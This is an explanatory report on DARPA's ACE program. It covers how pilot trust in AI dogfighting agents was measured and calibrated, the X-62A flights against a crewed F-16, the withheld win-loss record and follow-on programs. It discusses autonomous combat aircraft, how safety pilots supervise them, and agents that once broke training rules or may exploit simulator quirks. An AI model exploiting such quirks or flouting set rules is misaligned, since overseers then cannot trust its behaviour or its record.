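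Lt. Col. Patrick Highland, who worked on the experiments, said that a pilot who turns the AI on is "putting his or her life in the hands of an AI algorithm", as quoted in Corridor Business Journal's *UI flight expert briefs DARPA on AI in aerial combat*. That wasn't quite true of these flights, because in at least some of them the agent only gave directions and a human pilot followed them. On those flights, the people being studied were trusting a colleague as well as an algorithm, so they may have been more relaxed than with the AI alone.

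In the main published experiment, nine pilots went through nine live-flight scenarios. Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, identified three possible signs of trust that they could measure in real time: whether pilots disengaged the agent, how much they checked on it and how hard they were working mentally. The researchers validated these signs against conventional ratings of trust, but left to future work the question of whether the pilots' trust was appropriate, too high or too low.

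The signs are also ambiguous. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out that the same decision to rely on a machine can reflect different attitudes. A pilot might leave an agent on because he trusts it, or because he is too busy to take over. Workload has other causes too, so a pilot's heart may be racing more because of the fight than because of the AI. Thompson's (2022) master's thesis from the same laboratory, *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, looked at how workload varied with the distance between the aircraft, their relative positions and the pilot's other tasks.

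Hefron co-authored a smaller study, *Measuring Perceived Agent Appropriateness in a Live-Flight Human-Autonomy Teaming Scenario* (Lyons, Highland and colleagues, 2022). In it, six Test Pilot School students rated how appropriate the agent's behavior was against opponents of low, medium and high difficulty. Their ratings varied with the difficulty. This supports Javorsek's rule of moving to harder scenarios gradually, because a pilot's opinion of an agent in an easy fight may not hold in a hard one. With only six students, though, the result is tentative.

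### From measuring trust to calibrating it

SoarTech, the company that led the first phase of the trust research, studied when a pilot trusts the agent too much or too little. In the June 2022 slides *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, Taylor (2022) borrowed a definition that compares three probabilities: the agent's chance of succeeding at a task, the pilot's chance of succeeding by hand, and the pilot's estimate of the agent's chance. A pilot trusts the agent too much if he thinks it is better than he is when it is actually worse, and too little if he thinks it is worse when it is actually better.

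Suppose a pilot would win 50% of his fights flying by hand and the agent would win 70%. If he thinks the agent would win only 40%, he will take over and lose fights that it would have won. If he thinks it would win 95%, he overestimates it, but leaving it on is still the right choice, so this definition doesn't count his error as too much trust. The definition is practical, but his overconfidence in the agent could still hurt him later against an enemy it finds harder to beat.

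SoarTech built a virtual-reality cockpit display to correct such mistakes. It showed the agent's estimate of whether it was winning or losing, its chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, and the direction and force of its next maneuver. Pilots found the winning-or-losing estimate useful, though some wanted to see it only when the agent was in trouble. The chance of winning was hard to calculate, and Taylor noted that it would be useful only if it were reliable. This is a serious obstacle, because calibrating trust depends on knowing how good the agent really is, and nobody may know that against an unfamiliar enemy. Taylor also pointed out that a display must sometimes reduce the pilot's trust in the system.

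In late January 2023, the Test Pilot School hosted what DARPA called a Trust Capstone event, which used simulators to gauge how well pilots and agents were aligned. *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (DARPA, 2023) said flights in the X-62A to calibrate trust would follow later that year. DARPA doesn't appear to have published results from either.

The most recent results come from Iowa, in work that ACE partly funded. In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) tested a system meant to help pilots divide their attention between the agent and their other tasks. Pilots using it did better at those other tasks, reported more trust and had a lower mental workload. These results are encouraging for Javorsek's idea of the pilot as battle manager. But more trust is an improvement only if the agent deserves it, and the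 agent's control of the aircraft was simulated in these flights.

### Trust as following the rules

Valpiani gave a very different definition in April 2024, when he and Hefron briefed reporters on the X-62A's dogfights. He said trust in ACE meant "compliance with these well-codified norms", the safety and ethical rules that human pilots learn. He wanted to know whether an agent achieved the objectives of a practice fight while obeying them. Javorsek had made a similar point in March 2021, when he called simulated two-on-one fights a step toward trust because they showed how agents handled rules about when they had a clear line of fire, according to AIAA's *DARPA Tests AI Dogfighting in Two-Versus-One Simulations* (2021).

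Valpiani's definition is easier to test, since engineers can check the flight data for broken rules without interpreting a pilot's heart rate. But it describes only the agent. A pilot might keep switching off an agent that obeys every rule, or rely on it in a situation the rules don't cover. The Iowa measures describe only the pilot, so a pilot who sits calmly through a dangerous maneuver looks the same as one whose trust is justified.

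The two definitions can give different results for the same agent. Falco would have failed Valpiani's test because it broke the training rules, but Banger trusted its aim.

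## How did Hefron present the first AI flights in a real fighter, and why did he not say who won?

Hefron presented the X-62A flights as evidence that testers could fly AI agents safely in a real fighter. When reporters asked in April 2024 who had won the dogfights, he replied that the question left out much of what the team had tested. Officials also withheld the win-loss record on national security grounds, so the public knows very little about how well the agents fought, though it knows a fair amount about how carefully the team flew.

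### The planned route and the shortcut

In DARPA's 2019 announcement, Javorsek said his plan to move from simulation to small drones and then full-size jets would end with "manned-unmanned team dogfighting". The hard part would be moving from simulation to real aircraft. In a March 2021 statement quoted in The War Zone's *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA’s Virtual Dogfights*, he said earlier efforts had been "brittle" at this point because some relied too heavily on quirks of the simulation. Engineers call the difference between an agent's behavior in simulation and in a real aircraft the simulation-to-reality gap. Testing on small drones first can reveal this gap without putting a pilot at risk.

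He expected the drones to fly in late 2021. Dogfights in L-39 jet trainers would follow in late 2023 and 2024, according to The War Zone's *AI That Bested Air Force Pilot In “Digital Dogfights” Headed For L-39*. Janes reported an earlier, tentative schedule in which dogfights between full-size aircraft would start in October 2022.

Hefron skipped the small drones and went straight to a full-size jet. The Test Pilot School already had the X-62A, which engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. The school had recently fitted it with a system that made it suitable for testing AI agents. In DARPA's February 2023 announcement, Hefron said that skipping the drones had saved "a year or more".

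That is plausible, but the program had probably already lost time. ACE's first dogfight against a crewed jet came in September 2023, slightly ahead of the 2021 schedule for the L-39s but almost a year behind the earlier schedule. The shortcut put the agents in a much more relevant aircraft, since the X-62A is a modified F-16 and the L-39 is a trainer. It also meant that the first real aircraft they flew had people aboard.

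### A real jet against simulated opponents

In early December 2022, four developers loaded their agents into the X-62A and flew it several times over several days. The developers were EpiSci, physicsAI, the Applied Physics Laboratory and Shield AI, which had bought Heron Systems, the firm whose agent beat Banger. An Air Force Research Laboratory program, which Hefron had helped manage before joining DARPA, also flew its software in the same series of tests. Together the two programs logged more than 17 hours, according to The Debrief's *DARPA’s Groundbreaking “ACE” Program and X-62A Becomes First AI-Controlled Jet to Dogfight*.

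The agents flew a real jet, but their opponents and weapons were simulated. Hefron said the team "didn't run into any major issues" and that the differences from simulation were "to be expected". DARPA's announcement doesn't describe those differences, so readers can't check his view that they were minor.

The flights partly tested Javorsek's worry about brittleness. An agent that relied on some oddity in the simulated F-16's handling would probably have flown badly in a real one. But an agent can also learn to exploit oddities in how its simulated opponents behave, and these flights couldn't show whether the agents had done so.

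Hefron said the AI had consistently beaten human pilots in simulation, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, but those simulations had no rules on how "not to break the airplane" by overloading it. The team added such rules to the software before flying it. Some of the simulated wins may have come from maneuvers that would have damaged a real jet, although Hefron didn't say so.

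### Dogfights with a crewed F-16

Over a couple of weeks in September 2023, AI agents flew the X-62A against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA made the flights public the following April in *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024). The agents flew defensive maneuvers first, then offensive ones, then nose-to-nose passes. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

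If that was their closing speed, two jets on a collision course would have had about 1.1 seconds before impact. A safety pilot can't do much in that time, so the team needed agents that would avoid a collision by themselves. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests*, the team developed new ways to train and test them for this. The agents also had to stay within the aircraft's limits and fire only with a clear line to the target. Kohler reports that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 flights.

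Air & Space Forces Magazine instead reported that the jets flew at Mach 2 and that all 21 flights came before the dogfights. The Pentagon's update counts 21 flights from December 2022 through September 2023, so its total would include the dogfights. The Mach 2 figure is probably a misunderstanding. Valpiani, of the Test Pilot School, spoke of "1,200 miles an hour of closure", and two jets flying toward each other at 600 miles per hour each would close at that speed.

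The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights, and the aircraft never came closer than 2,000 feet, four times the required minimum. Valpiani said the agents broke no training rules, an improvement on the agents of 2020, which had broken them routinely.

This record is weak statistical evidence of safety. Hefron said the pilots hadn't needed to take over in the earlier flights either. But even with no takeovers in 21 flights, the true takeover rate could be as high as 13% per flight at 95% confidence, by the method Kalra and Paddock used for cars. The agents also kept changing, so the flights weren't repeated trials of one system. They support Hefron's claim that a careful team can test such agents with pilots aboard, but fall far short of showing that the agents could be left unsupervised.

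### An opponent that reported its own position

At the April briefing, a reporter asked how the agents had kept track of the other aircraft. Hefron said both jets carried pods that formed a data link, which the crewed F-16 used to send its position and movement to the X-62A. According to The War Zone's *Next Big Challenge For AI Dogfighting Is Keeping Track Of Enemies*, he said the team had planned this from the start because it knew perception would be difficult.

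Hefron anticipated the objection that he was "piping truth data" to the agent, and answered that the data contained some noise and was less clean than in a simulator. Valpiani, at the same briefing, called it "perfect state data", so the noise was presumably small. Valpiani defended the arrangement as ordinary test practice, because engineers who change one thing at a time can tell what caused a difference. He said they had found "many deviations" from simulation even with such good data.

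This is a good reason to begin with a data link, but the flights therefore left the biggest weakness of the 2020 trials largely untested. Falco had relied on knowing exactly where Banger was, and no enemy will broadcast that. In *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Gregory Search, an Air Force test pilot, explains that fewer than 100 numbers may be enough to describe an opponent's state, whereas real sensors can produce megabits of data per second, which someone has to decide how to process. Radar can give ambiguous ranges, and an infrared camera can lose an aircraft against a low-contrast sky. The War Zone adds that a radar in the nose covers only a cone ahead of the jet, and in a turning fight the enemy is often outside it.

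Hefron acknowledged the limitation, comparing it to a self-driving car that performs well on a closed track and then fails in downtown San Francisco.

### Two reasons for not naming a winner

In his fullest answer, quoted by Defense One, Hefron said the question of who won "doesn't necessarily capture the nuance of the testing". He said the purpose was to show that "we can safely test these AI agents" in air combat. Officials separately refused to give the win-loss ratio for "national security reasons", and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Hefron himself cited classification.

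Hefron was right that a score alone could mislead. Some of the fights began with one aircraft at a disadvantage, and the team flew several versions of its agents. Winning half its fights would be a very good result for an agent that started on the defensive, but a poor one for an agent that started with the advantage. But the team could publish the starting positions along with the score, so this complication doesn't justify hiding the result.

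The case for not saying who won depends on secrecy. The Air Force might understandably not want a rival to know how its agents perform in a real jet, particularly when the work was feeding into a program to buy combat drones. But officials didn't explain in detail what harm disclosure would do, and outsiders can't assess it without seeing the record. They also can't infer the result from the silence, because the same argument would apply whether the AI had won every fight or lost most of them.

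In the 2020 trials, by contrast, the score was public within hours and viewers could see the tactics behind it, so C.W. Lemoine could criticize Banger's tactics and others could criticize the scoring rules. Nobody outside the program can criticize the 2023 fights in this way.

Outsiders can be confident that the flights happened, since reporters from the Associated Press and NBC watched a later one. But they can't check the safety record, whether the agents improved from one version to the next, or how much worse the agents did in the air than in simulation. Officials published facts that made the program look good, such as the unused safety switch, and withheld those that might not have. This may be innocent, but it gives the public a one-sided picture. Air Force pilots with access to the classified record may be better able to judge how far to trust the agents.

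### What the Air Force Secretary said

Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, was more open about results. In December 2023, after a DARPA briefing on combat between crewed and uncrewed fighters, he said "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test", DefenseScoop reported. He put this down to the AI's much faster reactions. It isn't clear whether he meant the X-62A or simulations.

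On May 2, 2024, Kendall rode in the X-62A while three versions of the AI flew 10 or 12 set-ups against a crewed F-16. He described the result as "roughly an even fight" in DefenseScoop's *Air Force’s Kendall* (2024). The F-16's pilot had 2,000 or 3,000 hours of experience, and Kendall thought the AI would have done better against a less experienced pilot. Tara Copp (2024) of the Associated Press reported in *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard* that about two dozen similar flights had taken place since the previous September, and that some versions of the AI were already beating human pilots.

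Banger, who had more than 2,000 flying hours, lost 5–0 to Falco in the simulator. If a similarly experienced pilot could hold the AI to a draw in the air, Javorsek was right to warn against reading too much into the simulated score. The comparison is rough because the agents were different and flew under different rules. An agent that has to obey the training limits can't use the close, head-on gunshots that won Falco its fights, so the rules, rather than the move to a real jet, may explain some of the AI's lost advantage.

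Kendall was also giving his impression of a single flight, and he was hardly neutral. He had said that ACE's successes contributed to his decision to go ahead with the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, of which the Air Force wanted more than 1,000. But someone selling the technology would have preferred to report a clear win for the AI, so he probably didn't understate how well the human did when he called the result "roughly even". His description is the closest thing to a public score from the X-62A's dogfights.

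### A human and an AI on the same side

When asked what came next, Hefron said it was a dogfight in which a human and an AI pilot would work together, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. DARPA's program page gives "human-machine collaborative dogfighting" as ACE's challenge problem, but in the September 2023 flights the human and the AI flew against each other.

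DARPA doesn't appear to have reported a live demonstration of a human pilot and an AI fighting together, though the Air Force may have flown one without announcing it. DARPA's short retrospective on ACE says that autonomous combat maneuvers continued in 2024, but it highlights the AI's fight in the air against a human pilot. In July 2026, the agency still described pilots commanding teams of uncrewed aircraft as something future tests would make possible.

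### From dogfights to long-range combat

At the 2024 briefing, Hefron described another project, VENOM, as the way to give the agents real sensors. VENOM began under ACE and converts standard F-16s into test aircraft for AI. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was controlling one of these jets in flight at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. ACE's contractors had designed the conversion kit, which automates the jet's flight controls and sensors without changing its core software. A pilot stays aboard and can flip a switch to take over.

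The X-62A is one of a kind, but the Air Force planned to convert six F-16s for VENOM. Those jets are still test aircraft with a human supervising, not AI-flown fighters in service. In 2024 Valpiani told reporters that there was no pathway to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

The X-62A has since started using its own sensor. In April 2026, an agent steered it toward a live target using data from an infrared pod, according to Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (2026). Lockheed Martin (2026), which makes the pod and developed the agent, counted 27 intercepts over eight flights. The target was a crewed T-38 trainer, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*.

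These flights begin to fill the gap that Hefron acknowledged, because the agent had to work from what a sensor detected. But an intercept is easier than a dogfight, because the target can stay in front of the sensor throughout, while an opponent in a close fight tries to get behind the aircraft. The Air Force's account doesn't mention whether the T-38 tried to escape. A new radar is next on the list of upgrades.

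Close combat is no longer the main aim. By September 2026, Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* described AI's mock dogfights as routine and fighting beyond visual range as the next step. AIR, the successor to ACE, will use the VENOM jets to develop its agents, then move the software to an uncrewed combat aircraft. AIR's new manager, Patrick Highland, worked on the Iowa trust experiments.

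Valpiani, who ran AIR until July 2026, said "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI will perform, and how far people can trust it, in the confusion of a real war. Shephard's *US pushes AI-controlled F-16s towards multi-aircraft autonomous combat* reported a plan to expand the tests from single aircraft to several over the following 12 to 24 months.
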